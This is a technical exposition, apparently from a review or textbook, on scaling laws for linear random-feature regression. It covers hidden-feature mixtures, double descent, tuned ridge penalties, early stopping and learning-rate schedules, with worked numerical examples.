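Each data point has M hidden features, which are independent Gaussians with variances λ_i = i^−(1+α). The label is their weighted sum, and the true weights are independent with mean 0 and variance σ_w². The model's only inputs are p random mixtures of the hidden features, given by the vector Ux, where x is the vector of hidden features and U is a p-by-M matrix of independent Gaussian coefficients. The model fits one weight per mixture to n training examples, using minimum-norm least squares.

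The mixtures allow the model's size to change without changing the task. If the model used the hidden features directly, p would equal M, so enlarging the model would also add weights to the target. Maloney and colleagues work through this simpler case. With noiseless labels, its test loss is zero once n exceeds p, so even a small model would be perfect given enough data. The earlier example with 100 equal-variance features kept the target fixed as p varied, but each added feature raised the test loss until p reached the interpolation threshold. A model of how performance improves with size needs both a fixed target and unequal variances.

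The hidden features represent the nonlinear features of a network, which can outnumber its inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the covariance eigenvalues of these images roughly follow a power law. Maloney and colleagues passed 15,000 images through a random linear map to a larger number of features. This did not extend the power law, because the extra features were combinations of the existing ones. When they added a ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the power law continued to higher ranks, up to about the smaller of the number of features and the number of images. Random mixtures of a large set of hidden features extend the power law in the same way and are much easier to analyse.

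### What the mixtures miss

For given mixtures, the target splits into a linear function of the p mixtures and a remainder. As with omitted features earlier, the remainder acts as label noise. Averaged over the weight prior, its variance is σ_w²Δ(p), with

Δ(p) = Tr(Λ − ΛUᵀ(UΛUᵀ)⁻¹UΛ),

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the variances λ_i. Δ(p) is the part of the hidden variance that p mixtures cannot express.

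If the labels are noiseless, the effective noise is τ² = σ_w²Δ(p). The earlier formulas for an underparameterised model hold for any feature covariance, so for large n they give

training loss = σ_w²Δ(p)(1 − p/n) and test loss = σ_w²Δ(p)/(1 − p/n), for p < n.

Label noise adds σ² to σ_w²Δ(p) in both formulas. Maloney and colleagues derive the test loss differently, using diagrams from particle physics to track the terms in the average over random matrices.

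Δ(p) follows from the previous section's results because the rows of UΛ^(1/2) have the same distribution as the feature vectors of p training examples. The trace above equals Tr(Λ(I − P)), where P projects onto the span of those rows. This is the signal that a minimum-norm model with all M features would lose if it had p examples. On average, Δ(p) is therefore about pκ, where κ is the effective ridge at which df1 = p.

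For the power-law spectrum, Maloney and colleagues give the approximation

Δ(m) ≈ k(m^−α − M^−α) + (2 + α − αk)M^−α(1 − m/M) for m < M,

where k is the constant from the power-law solution, equal to π²/4 for α = 1. When m is much smaller than M, this is close to k m^−α. As m approaches M, it falls to zero along the straight line (2 + α)M^−α(1 − m/M), and it stays at zero beyond M. The formula interpolates between these two limits. It closely matched a numerical solution except when m was below about 10.

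Random mixtures capture less of the hidden features' variance than the same number of the strongest hidden features would. With α = 1 and M = 6,000, the 100 strongest hidden features would leave out a variance of 0.0098, whereas 100 random mixtures leave out 0.0244. Both amounts fall roughly as 1/p.

### Exchanging parameters and examples

When p exceeds n, the test loss is

σ_w²Δ(n)/(1 − n/p),

which is the previous formula with n and p exchanged. The number of examples now sets the limit. Even with unlimited mixtures, n examples would leave a hidden variance of Δ(n) undetermined. The factor 1/(1 − n/p) is the additional cost of having a finite number of mixtures. The fit depends on inner products between feature vectors, and with few mixtures these are only rough estimates of the inner products between the hidden vectors.

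A short calculation explains the exchange. Write the hidden features of the training examples as the rows of ZΛ^(1/2), where Z is an n-by-M matrix of standard Gaussians. The feature matrix is then Φ = ZΛ^(1/2)Uᵀ. Averaged over new examples and true weights, the test loss is σ_w² times the squared Frobenius norm of

Λ^(1/2) − Λ^(1/2)Uᵀ(ZΛ^(1/2)Uᵀ)⁺ZΛ^(1/2).

Transposing this matrix leaves its norm unchanged and swaps Z and U, two Gaussian matrices, one with n rows and the other with p. A model with 500 parameters and 1,000 examples therefore has the same average test loss as one with 1,000 parameters and 500 examples. This equality holds for any spectrum but relies on the weight prior, so the two losses can differ for a particular target.

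Label noise breaks the symmetry, because each example has its own noise and the mixtures have no counterpart to it. The noise in the training labels adds about

- σ²p/(n − p) to the test loss when p < n,
- σ²(α + n/(p − n)) when p > n, with M much larger than both.

For α = 1, this is σ² with 2,000 examples and 1,000 parameters, and 2σ² with 1,000 examples and 2,000 parameters. It tends to zero as the number of examples grows with the number of parameters fixed, but if the number of parameters grows instead, it tends to ασ², the value found earlier for a model with infinitely many features. The training loss is not symmetric in n and p either, since it is zero whenever p > n.

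### A worked example

Take M = 6,000 hidden features, α = 1, n = 1,000 examples and no label noise. In units of the prior variance σ_w², the losses are:

| Parameters p | Hidden variance missed, Δ(p) | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0244 | 0.0219 | 0.027 |
| 500 | 0.0046 | 0.0023 | 0.009 |
| 900 | 0.0024 | 0.0002 | 0.024 |
| 2,000 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.004 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

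A model that always predicts zero would have a test loss of 1.645. The test loss first falls to about 0.0092 near p = 520, then rises to a peak at p = 1,000. At about p = 1,300 it drops below its earlier minimum, and it then levels off at 0.0021. Like the curve in Bach's example with random mixtures, this one has the initial U-shape that the equal-variance model lacks. If M is much larger than n, the first minimum lies at p = nα/(1 + α), which is half of n in this example.

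Maloney and colleagues instead halve the squared error and give each true weight a variance of σ_w²/M, so their losses have a prefactor of σ_w²/(2M). In this example, multiplying their losses by 2M = 12,000 gives the values in the table.

The formula very closely fitted the test losses from simulations of the model without label noise, which used the same M and α and a range of values for n and p. The exceptions were when n or p was around 10 or less, where individual runs varied a lot. The simulations also confirmed the symmetry between n and p.

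### Plateaus and the four scaling regimes

If n or p grows while the other stays fixed, the test loss eventually reaches a plateau. If either the number of examples or the number of parameters is fixed at 1,000, the loss never falls below 0.0021, however large the other becomes.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, had already distinguished two kinds of improvement. In the resolution-limited regime, the scarcer of the two resources grows while the other is effectively infinite, and the loss falls as a power that depends on the data. In the variance-limited regime, the more plentiful resource grows, and the loss approaches its plateau at a universal rate. Each regime exists for both data and parameters, which makes four cases. The formulas above contain all of them:

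| What grows | What stays fixed | Test loss without label noise | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | n, much larger | falls as p^−α | resolution-limited |
| n | p, much larger | falls as n^−α | resolution-limited |
| n | p, much smaller | approaches σ_w²Δ(p), with a gap of about σ_w²Δ(p)p/n | variance-limited |
| p | n, much smaller | approaches σ_w²Δ(n), with a gap of about σ_w²Δ(n)n/p | variance-limited |

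Bahri and colleagues explain the variance-limited rate without assuming a linear model. An average over n examples fluctuates around its limit with a variance proportional to 1/n. If the trained model depends smoothly on such averages, its expected loss differs from its infinite-data limit by an amount proportional to 1/n. A similar argument for neural networks gives a gap proportional to 1/width. In a deep network, the width grows as the square root of the number of parameters, so the gap falls as the inverse square root of that number.

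They explain the resolution-limited regime geometrically. If the inputs lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, the typical distance from a new input to the nearest training example falls as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If the model fits every training example and both model and target are smooth, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as the square of this distance. The loss then falls with an exponent of at least 2/d, or 4/d if the model is an accurate piecewise linear approximation. The exponents followed 4/d in experiments where small networks learned from data generated by other networks, but the relationship was less clear for standard image datasets.

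Bahri and colleagues observed all four regimes in linear regression on features from random ReLU networks, with MNIST images as inputs. When they shrank the images to different sizes, the variance-limited rates did not change, while the resolution-limited exponents followed the decay of the feature spectrum. In their linear model, too, the target has more features than the fitted model, and the loss with unlimited data is the same trace as Δ(p). But they solved the model only when either the data or the parameters are unlimited or nearly so, so their formulas do not cover the peak at p = n.

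### The form of the loss with a tuned penalty

A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. In simulations by Maloney and colleagues with the best penalty for each n and p, the noiseless test loss closely followed

σ_w² k(1/p + 1/n)^α

as long as n and p were both well below M. They found this form by fitting and did not derive it. In the worked example, subtracting a small correction for finite M, it gives 0.0267 at p = 100 and 0.0048 at p = 900. The penalty therefore hardly matters for the small model, but it reduces the loss of the model near the threshold by a factor of five.

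Similar formulas describe the losses of language models. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 528 language models on six datasets and fitted a formula of this kind with separate exponents for parameters and data, plus a constant for the loss that no model can remove. They caution that other forms may work too. The linear model has only one exponent because the same spectrum limits the gains from both parameters and data.

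The fitted form suggests how to choose n and p when their product is fixed, since 1/p + 1/n is smallest at p = n. Maloney and colleagues explain that each additional example provides information about one more hidden direction, and the model needs one more feature to represent it. Without a penalty, p = n is the worst choice. For α = 1 and M much larger than n and p, the best ratio is then three to one, with either n or p the larger.

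Noisy labels change this advice. When p is much smaller than n, the test loss above σ² is about

σ_w² k p^−α + σ²p/n.

The first term falls with p and the second rises, so the best p grows only as n^(1/(1+α)). For example, with a million noisy examples, α = 1, σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the best unpenalised model below the threshold has about 15,700 parameters, or 1.6% of the number of examples. The equal division of the budget applies when the noise is small compared with the hidden variance that the model still does not capture.

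### When the data runs out of hidden features

The power laws end when n and p reach M. If the labels are noiseless and p is at least M, then M examples determine all the true weights, and the test loss falls to zero at n = M, following the line (2 + α)σ_w²M^−α(1 − n/M) just before that point. If p is below M, the loss stays at its plateau of σ_w²Δ(p), however large n becomes.

With noisy labels, once both n and p exceed M, the test loss comes only from the noise and equals σ²M/(n − M). For large n, this falls as 1/n whatever the value of α. Beyond M, the loss would therefore fall faster with n than before if α is below 1, and more slowly if α is above 1. Maloney and colleagues confirmed both the sudden drop and the change of exponent in simulations with M = 1,000.

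They suggest that M could be found for a real dataset by looking for a change of exponent at a size that nothing else explains. Formulas without M fit the losses of language models well, which they take as a sign that those models had not come close to the limit set by M. But the good fit is weak evidence that natural language has a finite M, since these formulas would fit just as well if the data had infinitely many hidden features.

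M also differs from d, the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. Maloney and colleagues estimated d in simulated data from how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as points are added. The estimate was inversely proportional to α and did not depend on M. Data with a steep spectrum can therefore look low-dimensional even when thousands of hidden features affect the labels.

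### A guarantee for finite models

The formulas assume that n, p and M are all large. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents for random feature regression*, proved how accurate such formulas are at finite size. They studied ridge regression on p random features, where each feature can be a nonlinear function of the input. They showed that, with high probability, the test loss above σ² differs from a formula based on the feature spectrum and the target by a relative error of order

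1/√n + 1/√p,

apart from logarithmic factors.

Studying power laws requires the relative form of the bound. With 1,000 examples, 1/√n is about 0.03, so an absolute error of that size would be at least as large as the losses in the worked example, which range from 0.002 to 0.03. The theorem also allows infinitely many hidden features, and it applies to each target separately, without assuming a prior over the weights. It proves a formula that Simon, Karkada and colleagues had conjectured.

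If the penalty goes to zero and one averages over the weight prior, the formula reduces to the noiseless test losses of Maloney and colleagues on both sides of the threshold. It also extends their result for label noise to any spectrum. Above the threshold, the noise in the training labels adds

σ²(df2/(n − df2) + n/(p − n)),

where df2 is the effective dimension at the value of κ for which df1 = n. The first term is the cost for a model with unlimited mixtures. The second is the cost for features of equal variance. For the power-law spectrum, the first term is ασ².

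The theorem has two main restrictions. The penalty must be positive, because at p = n the formula grows as one over the square root of the penalty. Quadratic functions of the features must also stay close to their averages, as they do for independent variables with light tails. Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear features do not satisfy this condition, but they expect the result to hold more widely. Their formula closely matched the measured test loss for random nonlinear features of 300 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

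They also used the formula to find the fewest features needed for test loss to fall as fast as possible when the labels are noisy. Under the weight prior, the fastest rate is n^(−α/(1+α)), which takes about n^(1/(1+α)) features. For α = 1, the loss above σ² falls as 1/√n with about √n features. These results agree with the simple balance between missing signal and noise above, and show that tuning the penalty cannot improve the rate.

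Defilippis and colleagues use the regime names differently from Bahri and colleagues, calling the limit of unlimited examples variance-limited and the limit of unlimited features resolution-limited. In the terms used here, the power laws in both limits are resolution-limited.

### Do nonlinear features keep the power law?

The theory needs the spectrum of the features, but one usually knows only the spectrum of the inputs. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, asked what happens to a power law when data pass through a layer with random weights and a nonlinear activation. They proved that, for Gaussian inputs and a polynomial activation of degree q, the exponent survives. If the input eigenvalues fall as j^−(1+α), then eigenvalue j of the features is of order

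(ln^(q−1)(j + 1)/j)^(1+α),

except near the end of the spectrum, where the bounds are looser. Wortsman and Loureiro had found a similar result for polynomial kernels, which correspond to infinitely many features. The new theorem covers layers of finite width.

The theorem also shows how a nonlinear layer can create more useful features than it has inputs. A polynomial of degree q contains products of up to q inputs, and v inputs have on the order of v^q such products. The power law can therefore extend over almost v^q features. A linear layer can produce at most v independent features, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

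The logarithmic factor does not affect the exponent in the limit, but it matters at practical sizes. For inputs with an exponent of 1.31, Paquette and colleagues fitted power laws to the feature spectra of quadratic and cubic activations over ranks 11 to 200, and found exponents between 1.06 and 1.17. The exponent of the test loss, α, is the spectral exponent minus one. Using the fitted exponents therefore lowers α from 0.31 to between 0.06 and 0.17, so the theory would predict much slower improvement with data or parameters. Someone who applies the theory to a network should measure the spectrum of its features over the relevant range, since the input spectrum can be misleading.

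In numerical experiments beyond the theorem, ReLU features also had spectra close to a power law, with a fitted exponent at most 0.26 below that of the input. Using real images instead of Gaussian inputs made little difference, as the eigenvalues for ReLU features of CIFAR-10 images were within a few percent of those for Gaussian data with the same covariance. When the images were passed through several layers of a random network, the spectrum stayed close to a power law at every layer, but the exponent drifted in a way that depended on the architecture, and training changed the exponents again.

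The test loss may not follow a power law even when the feature spectrum does. Maloney and colleagues generated inputs as random mixtures of hidden features and passed them through a wide random ReLU layer. The spectrum of the ReLU features extended well beyond the number of inputs. But the test loss stopped falling once the number of examples passed the number of inputs, because the labels depended on hidden features that were lost in the mixing and that no function of the inputs could recover.

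They repeated the experiment with 784-pixel MNIST images of the digits 7 and 9, using 20,000 ReLU features. The test loss kept falling as a power law well beyond 784 examples. The pixels of a real image apparently contain almost everything needed to predict its label, and the nonlinear features make more of that information available to a linear model. Linear mixtures of hidden features can reproduce this loss curve, but they do not explain why the nonlinear features of real images are so well aligned with the labels.

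## Ridge penalties and early stopping

An overparameterised model trained without a penalty fits all the noise in its labels. With a power-law spectrum, this adds ασ² to the test loss, however large the training set is. A ridge penalty reduces this added loss but also shrinks the learned signal. The formulas for κ, df1 and df2 already include a penalty ρ, so we can use them to calculate how much a well-chosen penalty helps.

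### The best penalty

Suppose the true weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance σ_w², and the label noise is Gaussian with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of the weights given the labels is proportional to the prior density times the likelihood of the labels:

exp(−‖w‖²/(2σ_w²)) · exp(−‖y − Φw‖²/(2σ²)).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ²/n shows that the most probable weights minimise

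‖y − Φw‖²/n + (σ²/(nσ_w²))‖w‖².

This is the training loss plus a ridge penalty of strength

ρ = σ²/(nσ_w²).

The posterior is Gaussian, so these weights are also its mean, and, as before, no other method has a lower average test loss. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) points out that the average test loss of ridge regression depends only on the means and variances of the weights and the noise. The same ρ is therefore the best ridge penalty even if neither the weights nor the noise is Gaussian, although some other method may then have a lower average test loss than ridge regression. It is also the best ridge penalty for every feature covariance.

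With n examples, noise gives the fitted weight along direction i a variance of about σ²/(nλ_i), while the true weight has variance σ_w². The two are equal when λ_i = ρ, so the best penalty mainly shrinks the weights in directions where the noise variance exceeds σ_w².

At this penalty the equation for κ becomes σ² = σ_w²κ(n − df1), and the formulas for the two losses simplify to

test loss = nσ_w²κ and training loss = σ⁴/(test loss).

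The noise variance is thus the geometric mean of the training and test loss, whatever the spectrum.

### The power-law example with a tuned penalty

For α = 1, σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the formulas give:

| Training examples n | Test loss without penalty | Test loss with best penalty | Training loss with best penalty | Directions fitted, df1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.267 | 0.266 | 0.0004 | 10 |
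| 100 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 388 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 1,452 |

The penalty barely matters for small n, because most of the loss comes from signal that cannot be learned from so few examples. As n grows, this part of the loss shrinks, but the part from fitting noise remains. Signal outweighs noise in about (nσ_w²/σ²)^(1/(1+α)) directions, which is 100 directions for n = 100 but only 316 for n = 1,000. Without a penalty, df1 always equals n, so as n grows the model fits more and more directions that contain mostly noise.

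The rate at which the tuned loss falls follows from the same formulas. The test loss exceeds σ² by σ_w²κ·df1. For large n, df1 is a small fraction of n, so κ is close to ρ. Since df1 = (k/κ)^(1/(1+α)) for a power-law spectrum, the excess is about

σ_w² k^(1/(1+α)) (σ²/(nσ_w²))^(α/(1+α)),

which falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). In the example it is 0.157/√n, or 0.0016 at n = 10,000, close to the 0.0017 that the full formula gives.

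Cui and colleagues found that even with a tuned penalty, the test loss first falls at the noiseless rate n^−α and then slows to the noisy rate. The change comes at about n = (σ_w²/σ²)^(1/α), which is 100 examples here. They also analysed what happens when the penalty is chosen badly. If ρ falls faster than n^−(1+α), it becomes negligible beside the effective ridge that limited data already creates, and the test loss levels off as if there were no penalty. If ρ falls as n^−ℓ, with ℓ between 1 and 1 + α, the loss from noise vanishes, but only as n^(ℓ/(1+α)−1).

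### Tuning removes the double-descent peak

As in the model with random mixtures, a penalty matters most near the interpolation threshold. Take the earlier example with 40 training examples and 100 equal-variance features in random order. Each included weight has an average square of 0.01, and the effective noise τ² replaces σ² in the formula for the best penalty. This gives:

| Parameters p | Test loss without penalty | Test loss with best penalty |
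|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The peak is gone, and every added feature helps. With all 100 features, however, the penalty makes almost no difference.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that with equal-variance Gaussian features and the best penalty, the expected test loss never rises as n grows. For a model with all p features, it equals the average over training sets of

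σ² + Σ_i σ²/(s_i² + pσ²/‖w‖²),

where the sum runs over all p directions and s_i is zero in directions that the training set does not cover. Because of the second term in the denominator, no direction can contribute more than ‖w‖²/p, however small its singular value. An additional example cannot lower any of the ordered singular values, so it cannot raise any term in the sum. They proved a similar result for models that use a growing number of random mixtures of the features.

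The result does not hold for all data. In their counterexample, 98% of examples have the feature vector (1, 0) and the label 1, and the other 2% have the feature vector (0, 1) and a label of 20 or −20 at random. The second feature is pure noise, so it needs a large penalty, but a large penalty would worsen the estimate for the first. Because the same penalty applies to both features, no value suits both, and the expected test loss rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two.

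Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulation with 15 strong and 15 weak features. Unpenalised regression had two peaks, at n = 15 and n = 30, and the best penalty removed both. The best penalty also removed the peak for random ReLU features of Fashion-MNIST images. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, they varied the weight decay, a ridge penalty on all of a network's weights. With the best value for each network size, test error fell almost steadily as the networks grew, but no single value was best for all sizes.

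### More features and more data

Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that, with a tuned penalty, more data never raises test loss even when Gaussian features have unequal variances. Simon and colleagues resolved the conjecture with a more general theorem about random-feature models. When the penalty is optimal for each model, the predicted test loss never rises as n or p increases, and it strictly falls if the features can express any part of the target. The theorem holds for any spectrum and any single target, whereas a Bayesian argument would only cover the average over a prior. It applies to the large-size formula, whose predictions closely matched the measured losses of random ReLU feature models trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with varying numbers of features.

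Simon and colleagues explain the benefit of width by viewing a finite set of random features as a noisy approximation to an infinite set. Each additional feature improves the approximation, provided it comes from the same distribution as the others. The earlier example doesn't meet this condition because its most useful features come first. In that example, 14 features gave a test loss of 0.119 without a penalty, while all 100 gave 0.66 even with the best penalty.

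### When an exact fit is best

Under the weight prior, the best penalty is zero only if the labels contain no noise. For other targets, as noted earlier, an exact fit can be best even with noisy labels if the noise variance shrinks in proportion to the lost signal. Simon and colleagues give the exact condition for signals that fall as i^−b and models with unlimited features. For large n, an exact fit is best if and only if the relative noise (the noise variance divided by the test loss of an unpenalised model on noiseless labels) is at most

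(b − 1 − α)/(α(1 + α)).

For α = 1 and b = 2.5, the limit is 0.25. The target then depends more on the strong directions than it would under the weight prior, and limited data already shrinks the weights more than necessary. If the relative noise is below the limit, a negative penalty would work even better.

The weight prior corresponds to b = 1 + α, for which the limit is zero. For smaller b, the best penalty is positive even with noiseless labels, because the large signal in the weak directions acts like noise. The model with the best penalty can still fit the training data very closely. For α = 1 and b = 1.5, its training loss is a ninth of its test loss.

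In experiments with the tangent kernels of convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, test loss was lowest when training loss was close to zero. When Simon and colleagues added label noise, a positive ridge penalty gave the lowest test loss, as the theory predicts.

### Training time acts like a penalty

Stopping gradient descent before it fits the labels exactly also limits the fitted weights. Suppose training starts at zero weights and each step adds hΦᵀ(y − Φŵ)/n, where h is a small step size. Let the training time t be h times the number of steps, and let μ = s²/n be the variance of the training features along a direction with singular value s. By time t, the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−tμ) of the least-squares weight in that direction. With a ridge penalty, the fraction is μ/(μ + ρ). Ali and colleagues match the two by setting ρ = 1/t:

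| Value of tμ | Fraction learned by time t | Fraction learned with ρ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |

Both methods learn the strong directions and mostly ignore the weak ones, but early stopping separates them more sharply.

With equal-variance features and the weight prior, the average losses at time t for a given feature matrix are

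training loss = Σ_i (μ_iσ_w² + σ²/n)e^(−2tμ_i) + (σ²(1 − p/n) if p < n),

test loss = σ² + Σ_i [σ_w²e^(−2tμ_i) + (σ²/(nμ_i))(1 − e^(−tμ_i))²].

The first sum runs over the min(n, p) directions with nonzero μ_i, and the second over all p directions. A direction with μ_i = 0 never changes and contributes σ_w² to the test loss. The training loss always falls. In the test loss, the signal still to be learned falls with time while the fitted noise grows. The contribution of a single direction is lowest at

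t = ln(1 + nμσ_w²/σ²)/μ.

The model has then learned exactly the fraction that the best ridge penalty would give. But the best stopping time differs between directions, so no single stopping time is best for all of them.

The earlier problem with two examples and two parameters had singular values of 1.9 and 0.1. With σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the best stopping times are 3.3 for the strong direction and 139 for the weak one. Stopping at 139 gives an average squared weight error of 0.503, essentially the same as the best ridge penalty gives, while training to the end gives 1.003. The strong direction trains far beyond its best time, but this adds almost no error because noise barely affects that direction.

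### The limits of the resemblance

Ali and colleagues proved that stopping at time t gives at most 1.69 times the average squared weight error of ridge regression with ρ = 1/t. The unlearned fraction e^(−tμ) is never larger than ridge's 1/(1 + tμ), and the learned fraction is at most 1.2985 times ridge's, which is squared to give the factor of 1.69. The same bound holds for the test loss above σ² when averaged over the weight prior, but they could not establish it for every individual target. When the stopping time and penalty are each chosen optimally, the ratio of early stopping's error to ridge's is between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, it was 1.004.

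The better method depends on the target. Under the weight prior, ridge regression is optimal and early stopping can only approach it. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) likewise concludes that the best explicit penalty can be nearly efficient after long training, while the best early stopping cannot.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, compared the methods on each problem separately instead of averaging over a prior. They proved that, with a suitable stopping time, the excess loss of gradient descent (its loss above σ²) is always at most a constant times that of ridge regression. The reverse is not true, because when the target depends mostly on very strong directions, the excess loss of ridge regression can fall at a slower power of n even with the best penalty. In a direction of variance λ, ridge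 regression fails to fit a fraction of about ρ/λ of the target's weight, while for gradient descent the fraction is only e^(−tλ). For power-law problems with noisy labels, gradient descent reaches the best possible rate for every b, but ridge regression reaches it only if b − 1 is at most 2(1 + α).

### Early work on training and test loss over time

Early stopping is much older than this theory. Ali and colleagues trace it to a 1974 paper by Strand on ill-posed linear problems and to neural network experiments by Morgan and Bourlard in 1989. Physicists solved the training dynamics of linear models in the early 1990s. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020) connected these solutions to large modern networks. A first version appeared in 2017, before double descent became widely known.

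They studied Gaussian features of equal variance and averaged the two loss formulas above over the eigenvalue distribution of a large random feature matrix. Simulations with 300 parameters closely matched the resulting curves. Training for too long raised the test loss most at p = n. The model learns the directions with the smallest eigenvalues last, so early stopping avoids most of this increase. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the test loss at the best stopping time was within 3% of the test loss with the best ridge penalty.

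This near-equality requires small initial weights. Training never changes the weights along p − n directions, so any random initial values there remain as errors. If the initial weights have variance σ₀², they add about pσ₀²(1 − n/p) to the test loss of a fully trained model.

Advani and colleagues also trained the output layer of networks with a fixed random first layer, using 300 noisy examples labelled by a network with 30 hidden units. With early stopping, the largest network they tried, with 16,326 hidden units, had the lowest test loss. When they trained for much longer, about 60 hidden units was best. Their linear theory explains why more hidden units can be harmless, but the outcome without early stopping still depends on the noise.

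In *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (2021), Bodin and Macris derived the training and test losses over the whole course of training for nonlinear random features. At the interpolation threshold, the test loss passed through a minimum well below its final value before the double-descent peak appeared.

Stopping too early can also raise the test loss near the threshold. In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues studied gradient descent on noiseless labels. Their upper bound on the test loss still peaks near p = n, because after a fixed number of steps the model has not yet learned the direction with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

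### Training dynamics with a power-law spectrum

With a power-law spectrum, the model has learned roughly the first t^(1/(1+α)) directions by time t, those with λ_i above 1/t. The variance in the remaining directions is proportional to t^(−α/(1+α)). At the best stopping time, t = 1/ρ = nσ_w²/σ², this scales as n^(−α/(1+α)), the same noisy learning rate as for the best penalty.

*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) develops a fuller theory that includes the random differences between training sets. Each direction follows its own equation of motion, but all the equations share a term that depends on the whole system's past. Slowly learned directions delay the others through this term, so the lost signal falls more slowly than the simple estimate suggests.

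The paper's main results concern random noise added to the weights during training, not label noise. The loss from this noise grows as t^(1/(1+α))/n. Balancing it against the unlearned signal gives a best stopping time proportional to n and inversely proportional to the variance of the training noise. In the paper's units, where each gradient is a sum over the examples instead of an average, the best stopping time does not depend on n or p. The lowest test loss again falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), apart from a correction for the finite number of features.

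Kramp and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with α = 0.5. With 100 features and 100 examples, the predicted loss curves and stopping times agreed with averages over thousands of random training sets. Stronger weight decay limited the late rise in test loss but hardly changed the minimum test loss. In simulations with 1,000 features, the power laws held approximately, but the correction for finite size was too large to ignore.

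### Learning-rate schedules

Most large networks train by stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it, in which each step uses a small batch of examples. With a higher learning rate, or step size, the model learns weak directions sooner, but each batch adds more noise. Later steps gradually erase the noise from earlier ones, so the learning rate affects the final noise most near the end of training.

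Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, asked which sequence of learning rates minimises the test loss after T steps. Every step in their model uses a fresh batch, so T is proportional to the number of examples. For Gaussian features, they used an exact recurrence for the expected squared error of each weight. They optimised all T learning rates numerically, then used optimal control theory to derive the best schedule for large T.

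The answer depends on whether the signal, which falls as i^−b, falls faster or more slowly than the feature variances. The test loss above the effective noise falls as T to the power −c, with these exponents c:

| Target | Best constant rate | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, b > 1 + α | (b − 1)/(b + α) | (b − 1)/b |
| Hard, b < 1 + α | (b − 1)/(b + α) | (b − 1)/(1 + α) |

The weight prior lies on the boundary between the two cases. For α = 1, the best constant rate gives an exponent of 1/3 and the best schedule gives 1/2, the same as ridge regression with a tuned penalty.

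For easy targets, the learning rate should fall throughout training. After a fraction u of the steps, the best rate is proportional to

T^((1+α)/b − 1) (1 − u)^(1+2α).

Longer training therefore requires a lower initial learning rate. For hard targets, learning the weak directions takes so long that the rate should stay at the highest stable value for most of training and fall only at the end. The share of steps spent in this final phase shrinks as T grows. Both schedules require knowing T in advance. Schedules that lower the rate as a power of the step number give no better exponent than a constant rate.

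Numerical optimisation with 500 features confirmed the exponents. Bordelon and Mori also found that for easy targets, keeping the learning rate high and increasing the batch size reaches the same loss in fewer steps, though not with fewer examples. Optimising momentum, which averages gradients over several steps, improved the exponent for hard targets, but they have no formula for the improvement.

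Bordelon and Mori then looked for the two patterns in real networks. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-5M, a much larger version of CIFAR-10, the best initial learning rate of a falling schedule stayed about the same as training became longer, as in the hard case. For a language model with 125 million parameters, the best initial rate fell with longer training, as in the easy case. The agreement is only qualitative. The language model used the Adam optimiser, which the theory does not cover, and they did not predict either pattern from measured values of α and b.

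## Predicting the test loss of real networks' kernels

Applying the linear theory to a real network relies on two claims. The first is that the formulas predict the test loss of linear regression on the network's gradient features, which are not Gaussian. The second is that this regression predicts the test loss of the network itself. The second claim can fail even when the first holds, because a network's features can change during training. In their 2026 review, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the regression comes close to the network when a pretrained language model is fine-tuned on a new task. Most of the experiments on real data, however, test the first claim.

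### Regression on the gradients of image classifiers

The largest of these tests is in *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022). It used residual networks (ResNets), a common type of image classifier, with 18 to 101 layers. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST, Flowers-102 and Food-101. Some networks had random weights. The others had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then given new output layers with random weights.

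The experiments used the gradient of the network's output with respect to every parameter as fixed features. A ResNet-101 has 44 million parameters, so the feature matrix for the 75,750 images of Food-101 would have been enormous. The experiments used the 75,750-by-75,750 kernel matrix instead.

A classifier has one output per class. When the output layer is random, the gradients of different outputs are orthogonal on average and have the same expected kernel. Wei and colleagues therefore computed the kernel for a single random output and used it for every class. They ran one ridge regression per class, with labels of 1 for images in the class and 0 for the rest, shifted to have mean zero. They summed the losses over all classes, so that always predicting zero gives a loss of at most 1.

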